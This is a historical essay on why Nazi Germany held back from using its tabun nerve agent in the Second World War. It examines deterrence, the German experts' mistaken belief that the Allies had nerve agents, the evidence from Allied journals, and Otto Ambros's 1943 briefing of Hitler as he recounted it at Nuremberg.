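# Germany's mistaken belief in Allied nerve agents and the non-use of gas in the Second World War

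## Poison gas, nerve agents and the threat of reprisal before 1943

Tabun and sarin are nerve agents, poisons that block the enzyme which switches off nerve signals. German chemists discovered both in the 1930s, and Germany made thousands of tons of tabun during the Second World War. Its enemies had no nerve agents. Yet Germany did not use them in battle before its defeat in 1945, and historians still disagree about why. One explanation is that German experts mistakenly believed, and told Adolf Hitler, that the Allies probably had nerve agents too.

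Other restraints also kept Germany from using gas, and many of them dated from the First World War. How much its mistaken belief in Allied nerve agents mattered depends on those restraints.

### Gas from 1915 to 1918

On 22 April 1915, the German army released 150 tons of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, where the wind was blowing towards the British and French trenches. The cloud passed over them within a few minutes. In *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*, Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues count at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured.

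Other armies followed. Pitschmann (2014), in *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, argues that gas spread most immediately because shells were scarce and the front had stopped moving. Gas never restored a war of movement, but by 1918 it was used in every large battle, and the main powers had made more than 200,000 tons of it. Choking gases such as chlorine and phosgene came first, followed by mustard gas, which causes blisters. Historians call the conflict the chemist's war, and Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, attributes the label to how the belligerents mobilised their scientists and engineers.

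By Pitschmann's figures, gas put about a million soldiers out of action in the First World War and killed roughly a tenth of them, a small share of the war's ten million or so deaths. Its reputation came from its psychological effect. Fritz Haber, the chemist who had led Germany's gas effort, argued in 1924 that men get used to shellfire because one explosion feels much like the next, whereas each unfamiliar gas strains the nerves afresh. *The Rise of CB Weapons*, a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1971), traces later German doctrine to Haber's lectures. According to General Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops in the Second World War, the Germans believed that gas did more by demoralising people than by killing them. He was thinking mainly of soldiers, but the reasoning also applied to civilians, whom bombers could reach by the 1930s.

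### The Geneva Protocol and its reservations

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to possess, make or import chemical weapons. A rule for other states came from a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in Geneva in 1925. The American delegation first proposed only a ban on exporting poison gas. Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that delegates objected that such a ban would favour countries with a chemical industry over those without one, and that it had little value unless states also gave up using gas. The conference produced a separate document, the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of gas and bacteriological methods in war. Delegates signed it on 17 June 1925, and it came into force on 8 February 1928.

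The Geneva Protocol left states free to develop, manufacture and store gas. Its ban on use was also limited. The parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", which Zanders reads as making the Protocol a contract. If one belligerent broke it, the other could answer with gas, and a state that had never joined had no claim to its protection.

When they ratified the Geneva Protocol, many governments spelled out that they would be bound only towards other parties, and only for as long as the enemy and its allies also kept the rule. *Geneva Protocol*, a profile of the treaty by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the example of France, which ratified in May 1926 with such a reservation. The Soviet Union and later Britain entered similar ones. The profile concludes that these reservations and the treaty's contractual form together turned a ban on gas into a promise not to use it first.

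Germany ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1929 without reservation. SIPRI's guess is that Germany could not have retaliated with gas at the time and hoped the treaty would restrain countries that could. Meanwhile, German officers were secretly testing gas in Russia with the Red Army. Anyone who talked about the project risked execution, and those who knew about it regarded it as a first step towards being able to retaliate. The lack of a reservation probably made little legal difference, since Zanders reads the treaty as a contract that already included the right to retaliate. The United States and Japan had not ratified it when the war began.

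A rule of this kind depends heavily on deterrence, which means restraining a rival by making it believe that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. The threat here was retaliation in kind, which means answering an attack with the same class of weapon, in this case gas. Since deterrence depends on what the rival believes, a stockpile that does not exist can deter very well if the rival is convinced that it does, while a real one has no deterrent effect if the rival has never heard of it.

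Leaders on both sides publicly warned that they would retaliate if gas was used. Hitler told the Reichstag on 1 September 1939 that "whoever fights with poison gas will be fought with poison gas". Germany and Britain both reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol that month. After the Soviet government warned him that Germany might use gas on the eastern front, Winston Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would treat such an attack as an attack on itself and would use its growing air superiority to wage gas warfare against military targets across Germany. A month later, Franklin Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning over its use of gas in China.

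The German declarations reflected a lack of confidence that is hard to reconcile with the size of Germany's gas stocks. At the outbreak of war Germany had some 12,000 tons of poison gas, four-fifths of it mustard gas, though it had loaded only a small part into weapons. Britain, facing invasion in the summer of 1940, had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas. Yet Ochsner recalled that by 1937 and 1938 the responsible German authorities thought their country had fallen further behind in gas than in any other arm, with its cities especially exposed, and had concluded that it was vital to Germany that nobody use gas. SIPRI cautions that this is one man's account, written after the war. It fits SIPRI's wider finding that German specialists kept overestimating their enemies' gas programmes during the war, and it means that Germany was already overestimating its enemies before any question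 of nerve agents arose.

### How tabun became a military secret

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, the largest German chemical company, discovered tabun while looking for insecticides. He was working on organophosphates, the family of phosphorus compounds that includes nerve agents and many insecticides. *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a medical review, dates the discovery to 23 December 1936. Schrader first learned how tabun affected people when a drop spilled and his pupils narrowed, his breathing tightened and his head ached.

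A 1935 decree required anyone in industry or the universities who came across a highly toxic substance to send a sample to the army's gas laboratory at Berlin-Spandau, which was searching for new weapons. IG Farben therefore had to send in such a substance, even a failed insecticide, whether or not anyone there saw its military value.

The army then made the work secret. The fullest early account of how this secrecy worked comes from a team of mostly British and American officers under Wing Commander A. K. Mills, who questioned German gas specialists on Lüneburg Heath in the spring of 1945. Mills writes in *Chemical Warfare Installations in the Munsterlager Area* that a branch of the army ordnance office called Wa Prüf 9 ran the whole programme, and that laboratory staff learned only as much about gas warfare as their work required. The air force heard of a new compound only at the last stage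 of testing. The SS, which had its own chemical section, could get nothing from Wa Prüf 9 without special permission. The patents were also secret, though the older scientific literature on organophosphates remained publicly available.

Germany's secrecy about its nerve agents also had a drawback that seems to have gone unremarked. Pitschmann thinks Allied intelligence most likely did not know that the agents existed. If so, they added nothing to the deterrent effect of Germany's mustard gas.

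Sarin, which is even more poisonous, followed in 1938. Accounts differ over Schrader's part in the later work on the two agents. A 2009 article on Oxford University Press's blog says the military, "mesmerized" by tabun, installed him in a new, well-equipped laboratory at Elberfeld to continue the research. SIPRI agrees that he first prepared both substances at Elberfeld, but found no published record that he kept working on them after reporting them, and credits Wa Prüf 9 with developing them as weapons. Schrader himself said the same. SIPRI's account seems better founded, because although Schrader had an obvious reason after the war to play down his role, members of Wa Prüf 9 supported his account and had no such reason to claim the work.

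Nerves signal to muscles by releasing a chemical messenger, acetylcholine, which an enzyme normally clears away at once. Břízová and Pitschmann (2023) explain in *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* that nerve agents disable this enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up to poisonous levels and the signal never stops. Phosgene injures the lungs until they fill with fluid, and mustard gas burns and blisters tissue. Both take hours, whereas the nerve agent tabun can kill in minutes.

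### How much Germany made

The tabun factory stood at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. Its starting date is uncertain. The chronology that Mills's team compiled from interrogations dates the start of production to 1939, while SIPRI, relying on the US Strategic Bombing Survey, says the plant was completed in 1942. The later date is much more likely, because the medical review also gives it and SIPRI describes Germany in 1940 as still struggling to build its nerve agent plants.

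For the total, Pitschmann's history gives more than 12,000 tons of tabun by 1944, and Břízová and Pitschmann give at least 12,000 for the whole war. The agreement is worth less than it seems, since Pitschmann had a hand in both. Some support comes from the disposal records that SIPRI collected: in 1955 and 1956 Britain sank 13,000 tons of captured tabun bombs at sea. That is the weight of whole bombs, casings included, so the poison inside weighed a good deal less, but it does put the German stock in the thousands of tons. (The resemblance to the 12,000 tons of older gases that Germany held in 1939 is a coincidence.)

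Estimates for German gas of all kinds vary more widely. The Strategic Bombing Survey gives 62,000 tons, an American army evaluation 70,000 and a Soviet commentary 250,000. These figures don't measure how much gas Germany could have fired, because it stored a substantial part in bulk, and later in the war a shortage of shell casings delayed the filling of weapons.

Estimates of Germany's sarin production differ by orders of magnitude. Mills's witnesses said that Germany had made about half a ton, all of it in a pilot plant, while Břízová and Pitschmann put the figure at 60 tons. According to the medical review, Dyhernfurth was producing sarin heavily in 1945, which is difficult to reconcile with SIPRI's list of factories, where both sarin plants are still under construction that year. Mills's team did not inspect Dyhernfurth, so its witnesses may have missed some output there. The gap hardly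 matters to the question of why Germany held back, because even 60 tons would be about half of one per cent of the tabun, and any nerve agent arsenal Hitler had was therefore almost entirely tabun.

### What German experts thought of tabun

The specialists whom Mills's team interrogated were wary of claiming too much for tabun. They said that an ordinary respirator protected against it unless the attack came as a surprise, and that it suited only warm weather. It was also difficult to make and required phosphorus, which Germany was short of. They had higher hopes of sarin and meant it to replace tabun, but sarin also needed phosphorus, and nobody had fully solved the problems of producing it.

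These defeated men were talking to their captors and may have thought it prudent to belittle the weapon. The Germans had destroyed most of the recent documents that could have been used to check their account. Still, prisoners trying to minimise nerve agents are unlikely to have praised sarin in the same interviews. SIPRI also records that many Allied experts had a rather low opinion of tabun when they first obtained it in April 1945, and recognised the importance of nerve agents only after learning about sarin. Mills's own team eventually ranked the discovery of these agents as the outstanding achievement of German gas research, so specialists could evidently admire the chemistry while doubting its value as a weapon.

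German experts' doubts about tabun had a practical basis. Allied troops carried respirators, and Britain had made enough for its entire civilian population. Tabun was a warm-weather weapon that offered little in a Russian winter, and the phosphorus shortage limited how far Germany could make up for these drawbacks by producing more. These problems did not rule out ever using tabun, since surprise was surely possible at least once and the war had several summers. But they reduced what German experts expected to gain from it, and the less they expected to gain, the smaller the threat needed to deter them.

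### An unused monopoly

Germany had a weapon that no other country possessed, as Hitler would claim in May 1943, but did not use it in a war in which it accepted few other limits. Some of the proposed reasons, such as Hitler's own gassing in 1918 or his generals' lack of interest in gas, have nothing to do with how the Allies were likely to respond. The others rest on three different German beliefs, which are easily confused because any of them can be described as "fear of retaliation".

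The belief that the Allies already had nerve agents was false. A German who held it would have seen no monopoly to exploit, and would have expected the Allies to answer tabun with something equally bad. SIPRI writes that Germany could not believe the Allies lacked such gases, and that it had made this mistake by 1940, while the plants were still being built. The German research establishment was disposed to think this way. Mills's team was struck by how much effort German researchers put into chasing intelligence reports of new enemy developments, and by how persistently they did so.

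According to the imitation belief, only Germany had nerve agents, but the Allies would soon copy them once Germany had used them. A single dud shell could give Allied chemists a sample, and Allied industry was larger than Germany's, so Germany would surprise the Allies with tabun once and then face the same weapon in greater quantity.

The reprisal belief was the expectation that the Allies would answer any gas attack by using their bombers to deliver the gases they already had, such as mustard gas. It did not depend on the Allies having nerve agents or developing them later. Churchill had publicly promised such retaliation. German civilians were poorly protected against it, since by the end of 1942 the authorities had distributed only 28 million of the "people's gas masks" meant for them.

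One official could easily have held all three beliefs, which makes it hard to tell which of them kept Germany from using gas. If somebody had proved to Hitler in 1942 that no Allied laboratory had ever made a nerve agent, any restraint that depended only on the belief that the Allies had such agents would have ended, but the fear of bombers loaded with mustard gas would have remained. Evidence that German experts believed in Allied nerve agents is therefore not enough to show that Germany held back because of that belief.

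German fear of reprisal also changed over time. SIPRI judges that Germany was better placed than the Allies to attack cities with gas until about mid-1943. The men Mills's team questioned recalled thinking gas warfare improbable until that year, when Allied air superiority made an attack on Germany seem a real danger. The threat from Allied bombers was weakest in 1940 and 1941, but Germany was winning without gas and had no finished tabun plant. By the time it had tabun in quantity, the bombers were reaching its cities in growing numbers.

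## What German experts inferred from Allied publications

The Allies had no tabun shells for German spies to find, yet by 1940, by SIPRI's dating, Germany could not believe that its enemies lacked nerve agents. Its experts had only indirect evidence: some old chemistry papers, Germany's own patents, possibly a gap in the Allied journals and, later in the war, a few intelligence reports. Very little of this evidence concerned whether Allied chemists had discovered nerve agents, as opposed to whether they could have.

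### Published chemistry before the war

A compound that differs only slightly from tabun, and is also extremely poisonous, was already in print at the start of the twentieth century. Petroianu (2014), in *Pharmacists Adolf Schall and Ernst Ratzlaff and the synthesis of tabun-like compounds*, traces it to the University of Rostock, where a doctoral student named Adolf Schall made it in 1898 but misidentified it. His supervisor, August Michaelis, doubted the result and in 1903 published a correction identifying Schall's product as a mixture that contained the compound.

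Neither man noticed the poison. Petroianu thinks the early methods probably produced too little of it for anyone to feel the effects. In the 1850s, a chemist working on related compounds even tasted what he had made without harm.

A Soviet monograph on phosphorus chemistry repeated the Rostock work in 1940, which Petroianu takes as evidence that the information was widely available. The Soviet state press for the defence industry published the monograph, which might have seemed significant to a suspicious German reader. But the author could have copied the forty-year-old laboratory result without knowing what the substance does to people, and Petroianu credits Schrader with first recognising how toxic these compounds were.

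HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* reports that Frank Dinan, a chemist at Canisius College in Buffalo, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no reference to tabun. His finding is compatible with this history, because the literature of those years includes a near relative of tabun but not tabun itself. Otto Ambros, the IG Farben director who advised Hitler on gas in May 1943, dated the first publication of tabun to 1902. Petroianu lists no such paper, but Michaelis and his students published related work in 1901 and 1903, and Ambros may have been imperfectly remembering that work.

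The Rostock work was weak evidence of what the Allies knew. Michaelis's 1903 article runs to 130 pages, and a chemist who did not already know about tabun would have had no reason to stop at the compound that came close to it. Any German experts who read the article already knew about tabun, so they could see how close Michaelis had come.

A 1932 article gave much better reason to worry. Willy Lange and his student Gerda von Krueger had been working on a different group of organophosphates, which contain fluorine, and von Krueger accidentally breathed in the fumes. They reported in the journal of the German Chemical Society that within minutes the vapour caused pressure in the throat, difficulty breathing, clouded consciousness, blurred vision and a painful sensitivity to light. The symptoms took hours to wear off. They blamed the compounds themselves rather than an impurity, and added that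 "the effects are produced by very small amounts".

Anyone in London or Washington whose library took the journal could read this. A German official could reasonably have assumed that some Allied laboratory had followed it up, and one British chemist did work on the same group of compounds during the war. But people don't always act on a published warning. Germany itself discovered tabun through a second accident, in an insecticide laboratory, four years after a leading German journal had reported the first.

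The patents were no evidence that the Allies knew about nerve agents. Schrader applied for protection in 1937, partly with a colleague, Hans Gebhardt, but by Petroianu's account the two patents became public only in 1952 and 1953, so no Allied chemist could have looked them up during the war. The existence of a patent file was no sign that a clerk or an examiner had leaked it, and an official could have worried about leaks in the same way with any German secret.

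### Where the story of the silent journals comes from

German experts supposedly noticed that Allied journals printed nothing about organophosphates and inferred from this silence that censors were hiding a weapon. This is the best-known part of the explanation, but it is poorly sourced.

Dinan gives the fullest account, in an article written for an anniversary of D-Day. In his version, Ambros told Hitler that no work on phosphorus insecticides had appeared in the Allies' scientific literature since 1939, and argued that strict censorship of nerve agents must be the reason. Dinan cites the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister.

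Speer (1970) mentions neither Ambros's argument nor the journals when he discusses tabun in *Inside the Third Reich*. His chapter on the last months of 1944 describes party leaders pressing for the use of the gas and the chemical shortages that cut its production. His account of the gas itself is also not entirely reliable. He writes that tabun passed through the filters of every known gas mask, but the German specialists whom Mills's team questioned in 1945 said that an ordinary respirator kept it out.

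The attribution to Speer probably began when someone confused his memoirs with the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which tried Ambros and other IG Farben directors after the war. HistoryNet also credits the memoirs with the exchange in which Hitler claimed a German monopoly on tabun and Ambros contradicted him. The same words appear in Ambros's own testimony in the tribunal record.

The trial record does not support the story, however. Ambros testified before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he had told Hitler about the supposed publication of 1902 and about the patents, and had warned that other countries would soon imitate the gases and make more of them. He did not mention journals. The omission is telling because Ambros was on trial and wanted to show that he had talked Hitler out of using gas, so he had every reason to mention any further argument he had made.

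von Hippel (2022) is more careful. He writes only that Ambros "may have" misread the fact that American journals had stopped publishing discoveries about nerve gases. His footnotes for this lead to two modern histories, Robert Harris and Jeremy Paxman's *A Higher Form of Killing* and Edmund Russell's *War and Nature*, and not to any German document of the time. It remains unclear who first made the claim or on what evidence.

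The story could still be true. German gas researchers persistently followed up reports of enemy discoveries, so they probably read foreign journals closely. But it is safer to treat the argument as a plausible reconstruction of how some German experts thought than as something Hitler heard.

If Germany already believed in Allied nerve agents by 1940, the gap in the journals had lasted a year or so at most, and the United States was still neutral. A gap that short could have strengthened an existing belief, but it is hard to see how it could have created one.

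### Why there was so little to read

If German experts did notice a gap in Allied publications, it could have had several causes besides a nerve agent programme. Insecticides were military supplies. Russell (2001) says in *War and Nature* that in the Pacific malaria felled American soldiers eight times faster than the Japanese did. An army that could kill mosquitoes and lice had an advantage over one that could not, so its government had good reason to keep the means secret. Dinan says that the Allies classified all information on insecticides as secret. That rule would have covered any work on organophosphates, whether or not anybody had thought of using them as weapons.

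Von Hippel offers the narrower explanation that American military censors were blocking papers on the insecticide DDT. This can't be the whole answer. DDT contains no phosphorus, so a censor could block every paper on it without blocking any on organophosphates. American researchers also received their first DDT only in late 1942, too late to explain a silence that began in 1939. The broader policy Dinan describes fits better, although he cites no document for it.

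Allied chemists may simply have had little to publish. The first organophosphate insecticides were largely Schrader's work, and the earlier research that Petroianu follows came mostly from Germany and Russia. If British and American journals had never published much about poisonous phosphorus compounds, the lack of such papers during the war was nothing new, and a German reader who saw a sudden gap was mistaken.

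Part of the silence in Allied publications did conceal a poison, a compound called DFP that the British chemist Bernard Saunders made during the war and the British kept secret. *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors* says DFP was first described in 1941. It belongs to the group of fluorine compounds that had poisoned von Krueger, and it blocks the same enzyme as tabun does. DFP can disable or kill a person, and researchers still use it on laboratory rodents to study organophosphate poisoning.

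Anyone in Berlin who concluded in 1942 that the British were secretly studying poisonous organophosphates would have been correct. But the belief that the Allies possessed nerve agents comparable to Germany's went well beyond the facts, because DFP was much less poisonous than tabun and the Allies built up no comparable stock of it.

The Allies do not seem to have thought of DFP as a weapon in tabun's class either. Early in 1945, American chemical officers interviewed a chemist in Metz who had run a gas-detection laboratory for the Germans. In their report, printed by Cullumbine, Seydel and Munn in *Interviews on Chemical Warfare*, they wrote that he knew nothing of gases that affect the eyes, apart from tear gases, and "therefore nothing about PF", the Allied code for DFP and its relatives. The officers evidently classed PF with gases that impair a soldier's sight, which DFP does by narrowing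 the pupils.

### What silence was worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives a way of working out how far a silence like this should change anyone's mind. It combines how likely the rival's programme seemed beforehand with how likely the silence would be if the programme existed and how likely it would be if it did not:

P(programme | silence) = P(silence | programme) × P(programme) ÷ [P(silence | programme) × P(programme) + P(silence | no programme) × P(no programme)]

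The numbers in this example are only illustrative, and no German document contains such a calculation. Suppose a German expert in 1942 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Allies have a nerve agent programme, based on Lange and von Krueger's article and the general quality of British and American chemistry. He also thinks that if there is a programme, there is a 90 per cent chance that the journals will publish nothing about it.

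He should put that second figure below 100 per cent, because people who study war gases sometimes publish. When Lieutenant-Colonel Cullumbine visited Liège in November 1944, he met Professor Bacq, who had headed Belgium's medical research on gas before the German invasion. Bacq had kept working on mustard gas and tear gases throughout the occupation, and he gave Cullumbine dozens of published papers. The Germans had apparently never asked what the research was for, and British intelligence had never heard of Bacq.

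The expert also needs to estimate the chance of silence if there is no programme. Suppose he puts it at 10 per cent, because he can't think of many other reasons for chemists to stop publishing. In a hundred situations like his, the Allies would have a programme in 30, and the journals would be silent in 27 of those. The journals would also be silent in 7 of the 70 situations without a programme. A programme would therefore exist in 27 of the 34 silent cases, so the silence raises the chance of a programme from 30 per cent to about 79 per cent.

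Suppose instead that he knows about wartime secrecy over insecticides, and puts the chance of an innocent silence at 60 per cent. There are still 27 silent cases with a programme, but 42 of the 70 cases without one are now silent too. The chance of a programme is therefore 27 in 69, or about 39 per cent. He was fairly confident under the earlier assumption, but now the silence barely changes his estimate.

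Silence in Allied journals makes a nerve agent programme more likely than not only if the chance of silence without a programme is below about 39 per cent. If silence is equally likely with or without a programme, at 90 per cent, the expert should keep his estimate at 30 per cent. His conclusion depends heavily on how often Allied journals stop publishing on harmless subjects.

He could have checked that figure, at least roughly, by looking at subjects unrelated to gas. Von Hippel says the Germans already knew about DDT. If they had searched American journals for it and found nothing, they would have had an example of Americans hiding a substance that was no use as a war gas. It is not known whether anyone in Germany tried this.

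Even the higher figure of 79 per cent is only the chance that the Allies were working on nerve agents, not the chance that they had a weapon. If one such programme in three had produced something usable, the chance of a weapon would be about 26 per cent. The journals would look the same whether or not a programme had produced one. The secret DFP programme, for example, produced a real poison but no arsenal.

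### A Soviet physicist who inferred correctly

The same kind of reasoning can lead to a correct conclusion. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, went through the foreign physics journals in a university library in Voronezh. He wanted to see how Western physicists had responded to his and a colleague's discovery, two years earlier, that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. He found no response and no new articles on nuclear fission at all, and the well-known American physicists in the field had stopped writing about it. Flyorov correctly concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say so.

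Flyorov had much better evidence than anyone could have had about organophosphates. Fission had been the most exciting subject in physics since its discovery at the end of 1938, and physicists had published dozens of papers on it in 1939 alone. He knew who had been writing these papers and could see that the papers had stopped. There were few harmless reasons for so many physicists to lose interest in the subject at once. If he had put the chance of an innocent silence at 5 per cent, the calculation that gave 79 per cent above would have given about 89.

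Even so, Flyorov's timing helped him. American physicists began to withhold their results well before there was a serious American bomb project, because they were afraid of helping Germany. According to a history published by NIST, the American standards institute, many scientists chose not to publish after the first appeals for restraint, and effective control over the American journals followed almost a year later. In the summer of 1940 the papers were already disappearing, while American uranium research was still small and had very little money. Someone who applied Flyorov's reasoning that summer would have been right that physicists were deliberately withholding research relevant to a weapon, but would have announced an American bomb project more than a year too early.

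People also remember Flyorov because he was right. Nobody keeps a list of the scientists who wrote to their governments about a gap in a journal and were wrong, so his success is little evidence of how often such inferences are right.

### Mirror-imaging and the Soviet gas masks

German experts may have underestimated the chance that the silence in Allied journals was innocent. A likely reason is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival acts for the reasons one would have oneself. Germany had hidden its own work on organophosphates because of tabun, so a specialist at Wa Prüf 9 knew from daily experience that a country might stop publishing on the subject because of nerve agents. If he then found Allied journals silent, that explanation would have come to mind first. A postscript to Dinan's article attributes the German error partly to "mirroring one's own activities".

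Mirror-imaging could also have raised the expert's initial estimate. The Allies were looking for insecticides too, so they could be expected to have found tabun as Schrader had. This reasoning is fair, but it does not account for how much depended on Schrader's accident and on the decree that brought his discovery to the army.

This is an interpretation, and no known German document shows an official reasoning about the journals in quite these steps. The clearest example of such reasoning concerns gas masks. It comes from the record of another trial before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, that of Karl Brandt, Hitler's physician, whom Hitler had put in charge of improving Germany's gas defences. According to a statement in that record, nothing caused more alarm than the examination of captured Soviet masks. They protected against far stronger concentrations of gas than the Germans had believed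 anyone could achieve at the front, and they were much better than German army and civilian masks. According to the statement, one could conclude from this that Soviet scientists had developed new and particularly effective methods of attack, using either known gases or new ones.

The Soviet government feared German gas and had told Churchill so in 1942. That fear was sufficient reason to build masks with strong filters, even if the Soviets had no new gas of their own. The German interpretation makes sense mainly if one assumes that a country designs its masks to match its own weapons.

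The masks were particularly poor evidence for nerve agents. If an ordinary respirator stopped tabun, as German specialists thought, the Soviet Union would not have needed an exceptional filter to protect its troops from its own tabun. Very high concentrations of an older gas would have explained the design at least as well, and the statement's mention of known gases is consistent with that.

The statement also needs some caution as testimony because its writer was defending Brandt. He stressed how strongly Brandt had opposed starting gas warfare, so it suited him to present the gas-defence programme as a response to a real Soviet threat. Speer remembered Brandt himself being less sure, and thinking it quite possible that the hurried preparations were meant to enable Germany to use gas first.

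According to the same statement, confidential agents reported that the enemy was storing gas ammunition at Tunis and Dakar, and further reports kept confirming this. These reports may well have been accurate, since the Allies did send gas to the Mediterranean in case they had to retaliate. Von Hippel describes how an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs exploded during a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari in December 1943. But a report of gas shells in a depot does not identify the gas inside them. The agents' reports therefore supported the belief that the Allies would retaliate with gas, but added almost nothing to the belief that they had nerve agents.

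The reports from Tunis probably came too late to affect Hitler's meeting with Ambros on 15 May 1943, because Allied troops had captured the city only on 7 May. If the agents were describing Allied stocks, they had about a week to notice them, report them and have the reports confirmed. When Ambros contradicted Hitler about the German monopoly on tabun, he was therefore relying mainly on published chemistry and on patents that the public could not read.

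## Hitler's conference with Otto Ambros in May 1943

Historians know what Ambros told Hitler almost entirely from his own account, which he gave more than four years later as a defendant in Nuremberg. He was one of 24 men connected with IG Farben whom the United States put on trial between August 1947 and July 1948. The National Archives' *Records of the United States Nuernberg War Crimes Trials* (1976) lists him as a member of IG Farben's managing board, head of its synthetic rubber and poison gas production, and manager of several plants, including Auschwitz and the tabun factory at Dyhernfurth. He also headed the armaments ministry's committee on chemical warfare, which is probably why the ministry sent for him in May 1943.

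### The meeting as Ambros described it

Ambros told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he was called to Berlin by telegram and then flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia for a conference on 15 May. Speer was there with Walther Schieber, a senior official in his ministry. Representatives of the General Staff also attended, as did several directors of the committees through which industry organised arms production. Poison gas was the last item on the agenda and took an hour.

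Speer and Schieber opened with the military and general situation. Ambros then went through the gases type by type, using a table that compared the General Staff's requirements with German production and stocks. Hitler was disappointed because Germany had not met even half the requirement for most types. After some discussion of the reasons, he asked what the other side was doing, and he kept returning to that question as they went through the main gases.

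On this account the conference was a review of production and stocks, but later writers have recast it as a debate about whether to use gas. According to HistoryNet, the topic was whether to use it on the advancing Allied armies after the defeat at Stalingrad, and von Hippel describes a debate about using it against Soviet forces. Ambros mentioned no proposal to use gas, even when his lawyer asked whether Hitler had wanted to know if Germany could use it. He answered by describing Hitler's disappointment with the figures. When the lawyer asked whether Hitler had seemed to want to use gas, Ambros said that Hitler himself had not, but that people around him had.

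Ambros told Hitler that countries with better supplies of the raw material for mustard gas could perhaps make more of it than Germany could. This supported the belief in Allied reprisals, since the Allies already had mustard gas. Hitler accepted the point but replied that Germany had a monopoly on a special gas, tabun.

### What Ambros said about tabun

Ambros began his answer by saying he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad". This is a weaker claim than saying that tabun was stockpiled abroad, because a chemist can know about a compound that no factory in his country makes. Still, the statement comes closest to expressing a belief that the Allies possessed nerve agents, and most later writers have read it that way.

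The two reasons Ambros gave also concerned what the Allies could have known. He said that tabun had been publicised as early as 1902, and that sarin was patented and both substances appeared in patents. A foreign chemist could have learned from a publication or patent that tabun existed and what it was made of, but neither would have been evidence that any foreign army had produced it. They support the belief that the Allies had nerve agents only by making it easier to imagine how the Allies could have started work on them.

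Ambros finally said he was convinced that if Germany used these gases, other countries would very soon be able to imitate them and produce them in much larger quantities. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that the Allies already had tabun, because a country that has it does not need to imitate it. His whole answer makes most sense if he thought the chemistry was available abroad, did not know of anyone making the gas, and expected a German attack to cause the Allies to start. On this reading, the publication and the patents mattered mainly because they shortened the time the Allies would need to catch up.

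The imitation claim was also Ambros's best argument. Allied industry was larger than Germany's, so he was probably right about quantities. His claim that it would happen very soon was weaker. By von Hippel's account, the German high command ordered Ambros to build a tabun factory in 1939, and the factory started work only in 1942. Walters (2010), in *Did Nazi scientist save Allies from Hitler's deadly gas*, counts more than 300 accidents and ten deaths at the plant. Allied chemists with a captured shell would have had a head start and far more money. Still, Ambros knew better than anyone else at the conference how long such a plant could take to build. If the Allies had needed three years from May 1943, the war in Europe would have ended before they had any tabun.

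### What the retellings leave out

Popular accounts repeat Ambros's claims about 1902 and the patents but omit his warning that other countries would copy the gases. HistoryNet and Walters both end their quotations of his answer at the patents, although in the trial record the sentence continues into the warning. Dinan's D-Day article (2015) also omits it. Von Hippel writes that Ambros convinced Hitler that the Allies knew of tabun and could make more nerve agents than Germany, but he omits the warning's condition that Germany would have to use them first.

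The omission considerably changes the explanation for Hitler's restraint. If Ambros said only that the Allies knew about tabun, Hitler's restraint appears to rest on a mistake that a good spy could have corrected. If Ambros also said that the Allies would copy it, Hitler had a second reason for caution, which would still have applied if he had learned that no Allied country had ever made tabun.

The retellings also change how the meeting ended. Walters, reporting Dinan's argument, writes that Hitler was deeply disappointed to learn that the Allies might retaliate with tabun, and abandoned the meeting. According to HistoryNet, he "abruptly left". In the testimony, Hitler's disappointment comes earlier and concerns German stocks, and Ambros does not mention an abrupt departure.

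Ambros recalled that the conference also discussed a proposal from the army high command to expand tabun production, and that the plan was to go ahead. This fits badly with a dramatic exit. He said the proposal was withdrawn a few months later, but did not say who withdrew it or why.

The expansion plan makes more sense if Hitler was responding to the danger Ambros described than if he had just decided that tabun was useless. A country that expects its enemies to have nerve agents, now or later, has good reason to want enough of its own to retaliate in kind. It is equally possible that the army's plan was already under consideration and that nothing Ambros said affected it. Either way, Germany went on making tabun. In a letter of October 1944, Speer wrote that output had been 1,000 tons a month until Allied bombing hit the chemical industry that summer.

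### How far to trust the testimony

Ambros had strong reasons to present himself as someone who had discouraged Hitler from using gas. The prosecution had accused him and his colleagues of helping to prepare a war of aggression and of supplying poison gas for the murder of people in the camps. His lawyers were also arguing that Germany's poison gas industry had been too weak in 1939 to help prepare such a war, and a table showing that Germany was still far short of its requirements in 1943 fitted that argument.

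Ambros's lawyer helped him during his testimony. He interrupted the account of the meeting to ask whether Hitler had wanted to use gas, later remarked that the court could draw its own conclusions about his client's attitude, and asked Ambros to confirm that his point of view had been objective. Ambros also played down his position by describing his committee to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal as one of hundreds of subcommittees, although it had brought him before Hitler as the expert on gas.

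But some of his testimony worked against him. If Hitler did not want to use gas, Ambros had little to prevent. His lawyer asked whether he had told the supporters of gas warfare that he opposed it. He could have said yes, but he replied that the supporters were Robert Ley, who led the Nazi labour organisation, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, and that he had not known any of them. He added that he never spoke to Hitler again. He claimed to have given an expert's factual report, and spoke of preventing the use of gas only when describing a second approach, in August 1944. If he had been inventing the scene to make himself look heroic, he would probably have claimed more credit.

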